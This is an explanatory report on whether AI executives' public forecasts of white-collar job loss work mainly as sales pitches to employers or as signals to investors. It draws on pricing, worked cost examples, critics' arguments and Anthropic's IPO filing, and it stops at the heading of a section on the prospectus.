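# AI Executives' Statements About Job Loss: Whether They Are Sales Messages to Employers, and What the Evidence on Automation Shows

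## What AI executives have said about jobs, and to whom they sell

Since early 2025, the heads of several artificial intelligence companies have publicly forecast that their own technology will eliminate jobs, in some versions a large part of all office work. The best known of them is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, have made similar forecasts. In this report, a job-loss statement is a public claim by an executive that AI will remove jobs or has already done so. Critics say these statements are sales pitches, because the companies sell to employers, and the claim that AI can do the work of half the office appeals to employers.

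That explanation concerns the speaker's audience and motive, not whether the forecast is accurate, and people arguing about these statements often confuse the two. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the interview that made his forecast famous, Amodei imitated his critics ("You're just hyping it up") and told them to ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" Both sides can have a point, because a company with billions of dollars at stake in office software can still forecast the future of office work correctly. Readers can judge whom a statement is for by looking at where the executive spoke, who was listening and who pays the company, but they need data on payrolls, hiring and output to judge whether it is true.

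### The statements up to spring 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made an early prediction about AI and jobs in January 2025. He said on Joe Rogan's podcast that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could write code like a mid-level engineer. He added, without giving a date, that this would eventually reduce the need for people to do the work.

Amodei's forecast followed in May. The widely cited figures, half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost and unemployment of 10 to 20%, are the Axios reporters' paraphrase. In his less precise quoted words, Amodei described a future in which medicine and economic growth advance rapidly "and 20% of people don't have jobs", which the reporters present as one very possible scenario. He returned to the subject on *60 Minutes* in November 2025. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that AI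 would displace work from the lower skill levels upward and might leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very badly paid people (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*).

Altman's record is more mixed. The phrases people quote from him come from a conversation with Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, at a conference on capital rules for large banks. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he opened his answer on jobs with "no one knows what happens next". He then said whole classes of jobs would vanish, entirely new ones would appear, and the result would look somewhat like most of history. Later Peter Hooper of Deutsche Bank asked him which areas would suffer. Altman replied that some would be completely gone and gave one example, customer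 support, where he said AI could already do everything a human agent could, without mistakes. In the same answer he said he wanted a human doctor and expected programmers to earn more.

Altman was more optimistic in December 2025, when he told Jimmy Fallon on late-night television that he had "no doubt" people would find new jobs (Fore, 2025, *Even the man behind ChatGPT, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, is worried*). In February 2026, he told technology and policy leaders in New Delhi that AI would eventually run a major company better than any executive, but also that people always find "new and better things to do" (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*).

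Suleyman set the shortest deadline in the same month. *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) lists accounting, law, marketing and project management as the fields Suleyman named to the *Financial Times*, and The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes his sentence.

| Date | Speaker | Venue | Wording | Time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Zuckerberg, Meta | Joe Rogan's podcast | "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" | "Probably in 2025" | Axios |
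| May 28, 2025 | Amodei, Anthropic | Press interview | "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" (reporters' paraphrase) | One to five years | Axios |
| July 22, 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | Federal Reserve conference on large banks | "entire classes of jobs will go away"; some areas "totally, totally gone" | None | Federal Reserve |
| December 2025 | Altman, OpenAI | *The Tonight Show* | "The rate at which jobs will change over may be pretty fast" | None | Fore |
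| February 2026 | Suleyman, Microsoft AI | *Financial Times* interview | "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" | 12 to 18 months | The Decoder |
| February 2026 | Altman, OpenAI | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | "Current jobs are going to get disrupted" | None for jobs | Angelo |

Retellings tend to inflate these forecasts. Suleyman spoke of most white-collar *tasks*. TechSpot changed this to most white-collar *jobs*, and the headline over Angelo's article extended it to all white-collar work. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) turned Amodei's half of entry-level jobs into all white-collar jobs, though it mainly reported that Altman, Amodei and Suleyman had all softened their statements in May and June 2026. Judging a forecast requires checking the original sentence for what it covers, whether it says "could" or "will", and when it falls due. Amodei's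 window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, and Suleyman's deadline falls between February and August 2027. In December 2026 it is too early to judge either forecast, and Altman's statements about jobs give no date by which they could be judged.

### Three kinds of speaker

Nearly everyone in the table heads a *model developer* (a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them) or the AI division of one. Amodei and Altman are clear examples. Meta trains models too, but it earns most of its revenue from advertising, and Zuckerberg's remark was about Meta's own programmers, so he was speaking at least partly as an employer. Suleyman is also a mixed case. Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and wants to build leading models of its own. It is also a very large employer.

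Some software companies also sell AI *agents*, which are programs built on a language model that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, such as handling a customer's complaint from first message to refund. A prominent example is Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. These agents do work close to that of a particular job, so customers can compare the price with a wage. The vendor usually employs support staff too, so its chief executive can speak as both seller and employer. The distinction between these vendors and AI developers is weakening. Angelo reports that investors sold software shares heavily in early 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched agents for companies that covered many functions of ordinary business software.

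Jim Farley runs Ford, an ordinary employer that buys AI and has none to sell. In 2025 he said that AI would cut the number of white-collar jobs in the United States by half. On its face, that is a bigger claim than Amodei's because it includes senior staff. The critics' simple explanation, that executives predict job losses to sell AI, doesn't apply to him. He may have had other motives, since a chief executive who expects to cut office jobs has some interest in preparing shareholders and staff.

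### How the developers earn their money

AI companies charge in three main ways, as in the price list that inter.capital gives for Anthropic. Software developers and businesses can pay by the *token*, a chunk of text roughly the size of a short word, with no minimum commitment. Large customers can reserve capacity by contract at a fixed rate. Individuals can subscribe to a basic plan for $20 a month or a larger one for $100 to $200.

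Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, which required it to disclose its finances. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. That revenue was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company sells no advertising and puts its revenue at $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025.

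How an AI developer charges affects what it gains from job losses. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however much the customer uses the model. Under metered pricing, the developer earns more as customers hand over more work, and an agent that runs for hours uses far more tokens than a person asking occasional questions. Layoffs do not directly change the bill. A firm that keeps all its programmers and has each of them run several agents may well be a better customer than one that fires half of them.

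Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and a good deal of it from big ones. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, which predates the public accounts, puts the share from business clients at about 80%. The usage-based share is also 80%, but this is a coincidence, since individuals can pay by the token and companies can buy subscriptions. More than 1,900 customers brought in at least $1 million each over the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them at least $10 million, according to Franzen. The five largest accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, according to Sacra.

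Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that spending on the company version of Claude averages under $75 a month per user, or less than $900 a year, among people who use it for anything other than coding. Price doesn't measure what a product can do, but employers who spend that amount seem more like buyers of a tool than of a substitute for the person using it.

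OpenAI came to business customers later. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders in August 2026 that revenue from businesses had overtaken revenue from consumers. At the start of the year, about 60% of revenue had come from consumers and 40% from businesses, and the company had expected the two to draw level only at the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the American broadcaster CNBC. GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue passed $10 billion for the first time in July to September, with business sales double those of the previous quarter. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said businesses accounted for more than half of revenue, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*.

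Amodei's company focused on business customers early, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* credits that focus for much of its lead. When Altman spoke to the bankers in July 2025, most of OpenAI's revenue probably still came from people paying for ChatGPT, since consumers supplied the larger share even at the start of 2026. But he may still have been addressing customers, as he told that audience that Morgan Stanley and Bank of New York were major partners of OpenAI. TechSpot reports that Suleyman, in his interview, also talked about Microsoft's expectation of winning a large share of the business market with "professional-grade AGI", AI that performs at the level of a human professional.

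### Terms for job losses and their causes

*Displacement* means that AI does work that people once did, and that the employer cuts the posts or leaves them empty when people go. An employer that automates a task and moves the staff to other work has displaced nobody in this sense. Displacement can also happen without layoffs, which makes it hard to see from outside, because posts that are never filled don't appear in counts of job cuts. Axios, for example, wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that its managers must explain why AI won't be doing a job before they may fill it.

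*Exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could in principle do. If a paralegal's job consists of ten tasks of equal weight and AI can handle six, the job is 60% exposed. That figure doesn't show whether the law firm will employ fewer paralegals, the same number with more cases each, or more of them because legal work has become cheaper. Researchers usually build such measures from O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations and their tasks. Lichtenberg reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, applies a stricter test, based on what customers actually use Claude for, and found no occupation in the catalogue whose tasks Claude handles in full. Read literally, Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, and it was that exposure will soon be very high. Predicting job losses also requires predicting what employers will do.

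*Attribution* is the cause an employer gives for a job cut, which may differ from the actual cause. In 2025, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike cut 500 jobs and cited AI, while Microsoft cut 15,000 without citing it. Nobody can tell from the attributions alone at which company AI had taken over more work.

An *anticipatory layoff* is a job cut that an employer makes because it expects AI to do the work later. Axios described 1,500 corporate job cuts at Walmart in roughly this way, as preparation for a coming shift. Such cuts are evidence of what managers believe, but only weak evidence of what the software can do. Forecasts of job losses could also help cause them, if managers cut jobs because they have heard that everyone soon will.

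The term *AI washing* is modelled on "greenwashing", which means exaggerating a company's environmental virtue, and it has two senses. In securities law, it means overstating a company's use of AI to investors, for instance by advertising an AI-driven product that runs on ordinary software or human labour. In the debate about jobs, it means blaming AI for layoffs that have other causes, such as falling sales or earlier overhiring. This report uses the second sense from here on. An announcement can be AI washing in both senses. A company that cuts 500 jobs because it lost customers, but tells shareholders it replaced those people with AI, has misstated both why it made the cuts and how much it uses AI.

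## The case that the statements are sales messages to employers

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, wrote the most repeated version of the argument. In *AI can't do your job*, Doctorow (2025) argues that AI can't do your job, but an AI salesman can still persuade your boss to fire you and replace you with a chatbot that fails at it. The salesman in that post is Elon Musk, the boss is the United States and the workers are federal employees. Readers can accept Doctorow's claim that the sales pitch works while rejecting his claim that AI can't do the work.

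Brian Merchant, a journalist who writes the newsletter Blood in the Machine, presented employers as the customer in the title of his 2025 reply to Amodei, *The "AI jobs apocalypse" is for the bosses*. More than a year later, in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) wrote that after three years of forecasts from Amodei and Altman, AI was mostly making workers miserable and had not replaced them by the tens of millions.

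Parmy Olson, a technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, noted that Altman talked about a threat to civilisation in 2023, but that by 2026 he and his peers were talking about lost jobs and cyberattacks. "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch," Olson (2026) wrote in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Fear can sell a product because a warning about it includes a claim about its power. An executive who says that AI may put half of junior office workers out of a job sounds as if they are confessing rather than boasting, but they are also saying that AI can do those workers' jobs.

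Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, makes a similar criticism of AI companies' warnings in general. Tech Policy Lab (2026), a research group at her university, quotes her telling the BBC that they belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the argument about warnings of human extinction, but those warnings probably have a different audience. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) says that stories of catastrophe attract press coverage and impress investors, and doesn't mention customers. Warnings of job losses suit employers much better than warnings of extinction, because a product that can do the work of ten clerks is obviously useful to them.

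### The buyer and the wage bill

Businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and during 2026 they overtook consumers at OpenAI too, so the buyer is usually a manager rather than the worker whose job the product might do. According to the critics, vendors offer that manager a share of the wage bill. On his blog, the programmer Willison (2025) quotes Doctorow's description of the deal, in which your boss fires you, keeps half of your salary and gives the other half to the AI company. Doctorow describes this as a promise to investors, but investors get their money only if employers take the deal. He had already argued in a 2024 thread that nobody who invests in an AI company expects its customers to agree to higher costs.

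Doctorow illustrates the sales pitch with a hospital. *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, by Miessler, quotes a version in which the hospital fires nine-tenths of its radiologists, saves $20 million a year, pays the vendor $10 million and keeps the rest. Washington Monthly's (2026) review of Doctorow's latest book gives radiologists' average salary as $360,000, so $20 million would pay about 56 of them. Miessler, who works with AI and thinks Doctorow underrates it, does not dispute this account of the pitch, but he argues that the job losses will be real and permanent, whereas Doctorow expects employers to regret them and struggle to hire people back.

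One reason a vendor would want customers thinking about salaries is that its price looks small beside them. As the previous section reported, spending on the company version of Claude averages under $900 a year per user outside coding. That is a noticeable expense compared with other office software, but less than 2% of a $50,000 salary. A vendor that gets customers to think of its product as labour can charge more for it, or sell far more of it at the same price.

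Olson writes in *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about* that, until the two big developers began preparing to sell shares, their target audience was "businesses eager to harness tools that could slash labor costs". She adds that the audience has since widened to include investors and a more sceptical public.

### Advertisements and prices that refer to wages

Some vendors openly compare their products with workers. Billboards and bus-stop advertisements in San Francisco told employers to "STOP HIRING HUMANS", as Jacobin notes in its introduction to *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026). Artisan, a startup whose main product is an AI sales representative that finds and emails potential customers, began the campaign in late 2024. Its chief executive, Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, said afterwards that he didn't want companies to stop hiring people, and Artisan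 was recruiting at the time. The slogan was meant to get attention, so it is weak evidence of what Artisan believed its software could do. But it is good evidence that Artisan wanted to reach employers, since only they hire.

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, has called the company's AI agents "digital labor", a politer phrase that encourages customers to budget for them as staff rather than software.

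Pricing has also moved toward charging for the work AI does. Software companies traditionally charge per *seat*, meaning per person who uses the program, so a vendor whose product reduces a customer's staff can lose revenue. Intercom, which sells customer-support software, launched its agent Fin in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved case. Salesforce launched its Agentforce agents in autumn 2024 at $2 per conversation, and in 2025 added an option of about $0.10 for each action an agent takes. These are launch or list prices, and large customers negotiate. A price per case lets a manager compare the AI's cost with that of a person handling the same case, and it protects the vendor's revenue if the customer's staff shrinks.

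### When the purchase pays for itself

Suppose a company pays ten support staff $50,000 each, or $500,000 in total, to handle 100,000 cases a year, so each case costs $5. The company then buys an AI agent that resolves 60,000 of those cases at $1 each, close to Intercom's launch price. Four people can handle the remaining 40,000.

| What the company does | Staff cost | AI cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
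| Buys no AI, keeps ten staff | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Buys AI, cuts no posts | $500,000 | $60,000 | $560,000 |
| Buys AI, cuts one post | $450,000 | $60,000 | $510,000 |
| Buys AI, cuts two posts | $400,000 | $60,000 | $460,000 |
| Buys AI, cuts six posts | $200,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 |

On cost alone, the purchase loses money until the company cuts a second post. Each further cut adds to the saving, and cutting six posts saves $240,000, almost half the total cost. A salesman who talks only about faster answers is asking the customer to spend an extra $60,000, so he has a commercial reason to talk about cutting jobs.

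In this example, cutting six posts saves $300,000 in wages, and the vendor gets $60,000 of that, or a fifth. Doctorow's formula gives the vendor half, and according to Washington Monthly's account of his book, employers are willing to pay 80% of the wage. To get half, the vendor would have to charge $2.50 per resolved case. Competition between vendors probably keeps the price well below that, at least for something as common as customer support.

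The bill depends on whether the vendor charges for every conversation or only for resolved cases. At $2 per conversation, an AI that attempts all 100,000 cases and resolves 60,000 costs $200,000. The company then has to cut four posts to break even, and it saves $100,000 if it cuts six. The remaining cases may also be harder than average, because the AI takes the easy ones. If they take 50% longer, the company needs six people for them instead of four, and its total cost at $1 per resolved case rises from $260,000 to $360,000.

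But employers can profit without firing anyone. If the number of cases grows to 160,000, ten people and the AI can handle them all for $560,000, while people alone would cost $800,000. Nobody loses a job, but the company hires six fewer people than it otherwise would have. Even with no growth, the AI frees staff time worth $300,000 in wages, and the company needs to get only $60,000 of value from that time, a fifth of what it pays for it, to cover the AI's cost. Support staff might well produce that much by spending some of the time keeping customers from leaving. So the claim that the AI pays for itself only if jobs are cut is true for employers who count only costs, but many employers reasonably count other benefits too.

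Amodei himself describes this choice in the January 2026 essay that Fortune (2026) quotes. He says that companies often choose between "cost savings", which he defines as doing the same thing with fewer people, and "innovation", which means doing more with the same number. He wants to steer customers towards innovation where possible, to buy time, but writes that "any competitive AI company will have to serve some of both". This supports the critics, because it plainly acknowledges that replacing workers is part of what the industry sells. But the essay also urges customers to reassign people whose jobs AI disrupts, which makes it less likely to be a sales pitch for cutting staff.

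In *The billion-dollar justification*, David Stout (2026) argues that nobody can justify billions in funding by promising that people will work 20% faster, but that a promise to wipe out half of entry-level jobs might do it. His argument is mostly about investors. He closes by advising readers to ask who benefits from their believing a claim. That advice applies to his column too, because he is the founder and chief executive of webAI, which sells the kind of AI the column recommends. He favours AI that individuals and organisations control themselves over AI concentrated in "distant systems".

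### Why waiting looks expensive

A manager who reads a vendor's cost comparison can put off the decision until next year, but a public forecast that everybody will soon automate makes it harder to wait. In the example, a rival that buys the AI and cuts six posts handles cases for $2.60 each, while the company that waits still pays $5. If managers believe their rivals are about to do this, waiting no longer feels safe. The forecast can have this effect even if it is inaccurate, as long as managers believe it when they set the next budget.

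Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, calls this fear of missing out. On a programme by the public broadcaster KQED, she described the version aimed at managers ("you're going to have your competitors just leave you in the dust") alongside versions aimed at teachers, students and workers. Of these groups, only managers have a company budget. Hanna wrote a book on the subject with Bender, and an article about it on the Indian news site Scroll.in describes AI as a word that managers use to look like forward-thinking leaders. A reviewer for CAUT, the Canadian association of university teachers, says the hype is aimed at investors, managers and elected officials. For managers at least, it may appeal as much to their concern for their standing among peers as to their concern about costs.

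*A "White Collar Recession"?* (Battelle Media, 2025) describes a board meeting that John Battelle, a writer and media entrepreneur, attended in May 2025. The board was debating whether AI would take everyone's jobs when someone cited an article claiming that AI would soon do most of the work of doctors, lawyers and writers. Battelle shouted "Bullshit!", and the chief executive moved the discussion along. This is one anecdote, and Battelle doesn't report that the board bought anything, but it shows how a forecast in the press can reach people who approve budgets.

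Survey evidence that executives fear falling behind also supports the sales argument, but only weakly. IBM, which sells AI systems and advice on using them, surveyed 2,000 chief executives in early 2025. Of these, 64% said the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand their value. They also reported that only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected. But the question about falling behind covered technology in general, and IBM did not ask what had made the executives afraid. Their fear could have come from Amodei or Altman, or from consultants, shareholders or a competitor's product launch. Testing the sales argument properly would require asking buyers whether forecasts of job losses influenced what they bought, then comparing their answers with their spending.

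### Forecasts that help themselves come true

The philosopher Carissa Véliz argued on the *TED Radio Hour* that managers may bring about what a forecast describes if enough of them act on it. A technology executive who says that everyone will use AI for everything, she said, is "trying to get you to act" in ways that fulfil his vision. Axios quoted her in *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric*.

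Véliz was talking about the spread of AI, where predictions can fulfill themselves. An executive predicts that every company will adopt AI, and boards ask their managers for a plan. The managers sign contracts, the vendor announces how many customers it has, and the next executive cites the number. The prediction comes true whether or not the software is any good, because buying it counts as adopting it.

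For the loop to affect jobs, employers must also cut posts or stop filling them because of the forecast. Some appear to have done something like this. Naked Capitalism (2025), a finance blog, quotes a press report in which management specialists said many executives had come to see a large workforce as an impediment. Those executives pointed to startups with a handful of employees and millions of dollars in revenue. Some were following Amazon, which had told staff that AI would probably lead to a smaller workforce. Executives who follow Amazon may be acting on its expectations without knowing what AI can do in their own offices.

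A false forecast that AI will replace workers can cause job cuts for a while, and perhaps a good deal of harm to those who lose their jobs, but it is unlikely to cause permanent cuts, because firing people doesn't make software able to do their work. This differs from a bank run, in which frightened depositors can bring down a healthy bank just by withdrawing their money. If the AI can't handle the cases, customers complain and the company has to hire again, as the Swedish payments company Klarna did in customer service. Early customers' money also pays for better models, though, so an exaggerated pitch in 2025 could have helped pay for a product that made it accurate by 2027.

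### Control over workers as part of the offer

Doctorow has a further explanation for why employers buy AI, which doesn't depend on savings. *Taylorism and AI's shared sales-pitch* (Doctorow, 2026) compares AI vendors with Frederick Winslow Taylor, the consultant who sold "scientific management" to American industrialists more than a century ago. Taylor's men timed factory workers' movements with stopwatches and prescribed supposedly better ones, without asking the workers why they did things as they did. By Doctorow's account, the advice was bad, the workers got hurt and the businesses suffered. Owners paid for it because they feared that a workforce too large to watch might slack off or form a union, and Taylor offered them the sight of obedient workers. Doctorow thinks today's executives buy AI for much the same reason, and that this explains why some insist on it even where it raises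 costs and makes the work worse.

This explanation of why employers buy AI differs from the one in the table. Employers who buy it to save money should cancel when the savings don't appear, while those who buy it for control may keep paying. Rapid growth in vendors' revenue fits either explanation. It also fits a third, which Doctorow rejects, that the product is useful.

The historical comparison is also weaker than he suggests. Olson agrees that workers hated Taylor's system and went on strike over it, but she says it raised factory output and enriched the owners. If she is right, Taylor flattered the owners to sell them his system and was also correct about their profits.

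In an essay for Disconnect, the Canadian technology critic Paris Marx recalls that a little over a decade ago, the press warned that AI and robots would eliminate close to half of all jobs. Self-driving cars were expected to replace taxi and truck drivers within years, and politicians discussed paying everyone a basic income. Mass unemployment never came, but Uber built a workforce of contractors managed by an algorithm, and Amazon used software to set punishing targets in its warehouses. Marx concludes that the forecasts were "skillful marketing campaigns" that drew attention away from falling pay and weaker rights, and expects the same of the current ones. In many creative jobs, Marx says, employers now generate text or pictures with AI and hire professionals to fix them at a lower rate.

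Another reading is that the statements benefit employers through their effect on workers. Lutz Fernandez supports this with survey figures in *AI is Already Disempowering Workers Through Hype*. Even before the most prominent forecasts, 52% of US workers told the Pew Research Center that they worried about AI's future effect on the workplace. In a MarketWatch survey, almost two-thirds of respondents said that under mass layoffs they would take a pay cut to stay employed, and 53% said they would take on extra duties for no extra pay. People often refuse to do what they said in a survey they would do, but an employer still has the advantage when negotiating with frightened staff. This reading also accounts for the statements of Jim Farley of Ford, who has employees to pay but does not sell AI.

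Hanna told GeekWire that AI won't take your job but will probably make it worse, because employers imagine that the tools replace far more work than they do. Kelly Hayes, who interviewed Hanna for a podcast, writes in *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back* (2026) that eliminating workers is AI's greatest promise to business, but that employers far more often use AI to watch, control and devalue the workers they keep. If Hayes is right, vendors advertise AI as a way to replace workers, while employers more often use it for something closer to supervising them.

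### Whether frightening workers drives customers away

An obvious objection is that forecasting job loss would be a strange way to win customers, since people at the companies buying AI don't usually welcome a product whose maker says it will end their careers. Part of the industry agrees. *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes that description from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. A firm with money in AI has every reason to want effective marketing, so its complaint is some evidence that the forecasts don't work as a pitch, though a firm would also say this if the forecasts had begun to attract regulators.

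Critics reply that workers don't sign the contracts for AI products. Data from Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, lend this some support. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) reports the site's analysis of how reviewers in different jobs write about AI. Directors and more senior staff, who have the most say over what a company buys, were the most positive. Sales managers were positive by about two to one, while insurance claims adjusters were so hostile that Merchant said he was unprepared for it. However, people who choose to post reviews are not a random sample of workers, and Glassdoor measured opinions, not purchases.

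Software engineers also wrote more positively than negatively about AI, even though Zuckerberg and others had said AI would take over their work first. Either the forecasts hadn't frightened them or they liked the tools anyway.

The reply is weaker where the vendor charges by use, because a signed contract then brings in little if resentful employees avoid the product. Many programmers also choose their own coding tools and pay by the token, with no manager involved. Consumers supplied most of OpenAI's revenue until partway through 2026, so before then a forecast that pleased employers could annoy the customers who brought in more of the money. The sales argument therefore fits vendors such as Artisan best, since a manager buys the agent and no employee has to like it. It fits the developers of general-purpose models less well, although their forecasts are the ones that made the headlines.

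Another objection comes from Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, who says that AI executives' long record of words and actions shows that they sincerely believe their warnings, though he was discussing an AI catastrophe more than jobs. In *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) grants that some do, but he thinks they share the boardroom with cynics who repeat the same story because it persuades employers to fire workers and send their salaries to AI companies. That seems a realistic picture of a large company, but it makes the argument harder to test. If sincere and insincere executives would say the same thing, proof of sincerity can't refute the sales reading, and the sales reading can't explain why a particular executive spoke.

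## The case that the statements are addressed to investors

Doctorow describes the splitting of a fired worker's salary as a promise to investors, who pay for AI models years before any employer saves a wage. A rival explanation of the job-loss statements is therefore that executives make them mainly to suggest to investors how large AI companies' revenue could become, rather than to sell to employers. Fast Company's *The hidden logic behind AI CEOs’ job loss warnings* (2026) combines the two explanations, arguing that the warnings may sound like transparency but also reinforce the story that investors and companies tell about an AI-powered economy.

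AI developers depend on investors' optimism more than most software companies do. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion when it filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). By late August, press reports put its expected value at listing at $2 trillion. Sacra's figures imply revenue of about $35 billion for the twelve months to September, so a buyer at $2 trillion would pay more than 50 times a year's sales, mostly for revenue the company hasn't earned yet.

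Anthropic has also committed to buying $637 billion of computing power, about 18 years of revenue at the recent rate, according to Fried (2026) in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion. The contracts run for years and require minimum payments however little capacity Anthropic uses, while many of its customers pay by usage and can leave when they like. Shareholders therefore have to believe that demand will keep growing. But Anthropic doesn't need frightening headlines to pay next year's bills. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion.

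### How an addressable market works

Companies that want to sell shares usually publish a *total addressable market*, the yearly revenue they would have if they captured every sale in their market. Bankers build the figure from industry data and their own models, and it depends heavily on what they count as the market. Suppose a company sells payroll software to small firms. If two million firms could each pay $500 a year for such software, the market is $1 billion. If the company argues instead that the same software could do the work of payroll clerks, on which each firm spends $10,000 a year, the market is $20 billion.

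Uber did something like this before it listed in 2019. It counted the mileage of every private car and all public transport in the world and arrived at a market of $6 trillion. Some analysts criticised the figure at the time as aggressive marketing. Dina (2026) recalls in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* that WeWork, the office-rental company, claimed a $3 trillion market in an offering it then abandoned.

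A high share price looks more reasonable when the company's potential market is large. Suppose investors who pay $2 trillion for Anthropic eventually want it to earn 5% of that, or $100 billion, in yearly profit. If a quarter of its revenue ends up as profit, it would need $400 billion in revenue a year. Ben Bajarin, a technology analyst whom Fried quotes, says businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on software. Anthropic would have to take more than a quarter of that, in competition with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. If the market is $30 trillion, it would need little more than 1%.

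### Whether the $30 trillion counts wages

In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was likely to tell investors its potential market exceeded $30 trillion. SpaceX had claimed $28.5 trillion before its own listing in June. Dina notes that the 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, less than a twelfth of Anthropic's figure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate*, notes that Anthropic's figure is larger than China's economic output and about equal to that of the United States.

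The *Journal*'s sources said that Anthropic started from the full scope of work that AI models could complete, rather than from a category such as business software. Critics of the industry would probably assume that the $30 trillion is the world's wage bill, or a large slice of it, but the sources were less specific. A law firm may pay a junior lawyer $100 for an hour and charge the client $400 for it, and an estimate of the market for legal work could use either number. A market estimate could also include work that nobody does today because it costs too much, such as translating every email a company receives.

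The link to wages comes from people outside Anthropic. Dina writes that Anthropic's approach counts human labour rather than software spending. Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that the market for products like Claude is "essentially the labor market" for whatever work they produce. He was explaining how a company could justify such a figure, not describing Anthropic's calculation, though he may well be right about the company's reasoning.

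The size of the number supports his reading. Software spending would have to grow twentyfold to reach $30 trillion, so most of the estimate must come from somewhere else, and labour is the obvious candidate. Nolan puts world output at $120 trillion, and workers receive roughly half of it. If the estimate consists of wages, it covers about half of what everyone on earth earns, and nearly twice what American workers earn. That is a much bigger claim than Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs. It is also a different kind of claim, because an addressable market resembles a measure of exposure in dollars, with no deadline and no requirement that anyone lose a job.

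SpaceX's $28.5 trillion is harder to interpret because the company sells rocket launches and satellite internet as well as AI, and it rents computing power to Anthropic. Without a breakdown, the total can't be treated as a wage figure.

Measuring the market in wages also assumes that vendors can charge as much as the workers earned, but at that price employers would save nothing by switching. In the earlier customer-support example, a vendor charging about what Intercom charges received a fifth of the wages its customer saved. At that rate, AI that did $30 trillion of work would bring in $6 trillion for all vendors combined. Brunicki himself expects pressure on Anthropic's share, as companies adopt specialised models that run on cheaper open-source systems.

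### Which investors would believe it

Fred Hickey, who edits an investment newsletter, called the $30 trillion figure "nonsense" and accused Wall Street and Silicon Valley of extracting money from unwitting investors. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat the figure as a kind of mission statement. He said they will build their own forecasts from contracts and planned products, and pay more attention to nearer-term targets, such as Anthropic's reported ambition of close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. Small investors are more likely to take the $30 trillion at face value.

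The idea that the job-loss statements are addressed to investors is harder to apply to the forecast Amodei gave Axios in May 2025, because small investors couldn't buy Anthropic shares on any stock exchange at the time. Most of those who could invest were professionals, who had access to the company's accounts and less need of a news interview. They also read the news, and a dramatic forecast may have helped them persuade their own backers, but the interview was a rather indirect way to raise private money. It makes more sense as preparation for a public listing, if Anthropic was already planning one.

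Even among the public, a huge market estimate may not work for long. Dina notes that SpaceX's record estimate has not kept its share price up.

### What Anthropic told investors in its prospectus

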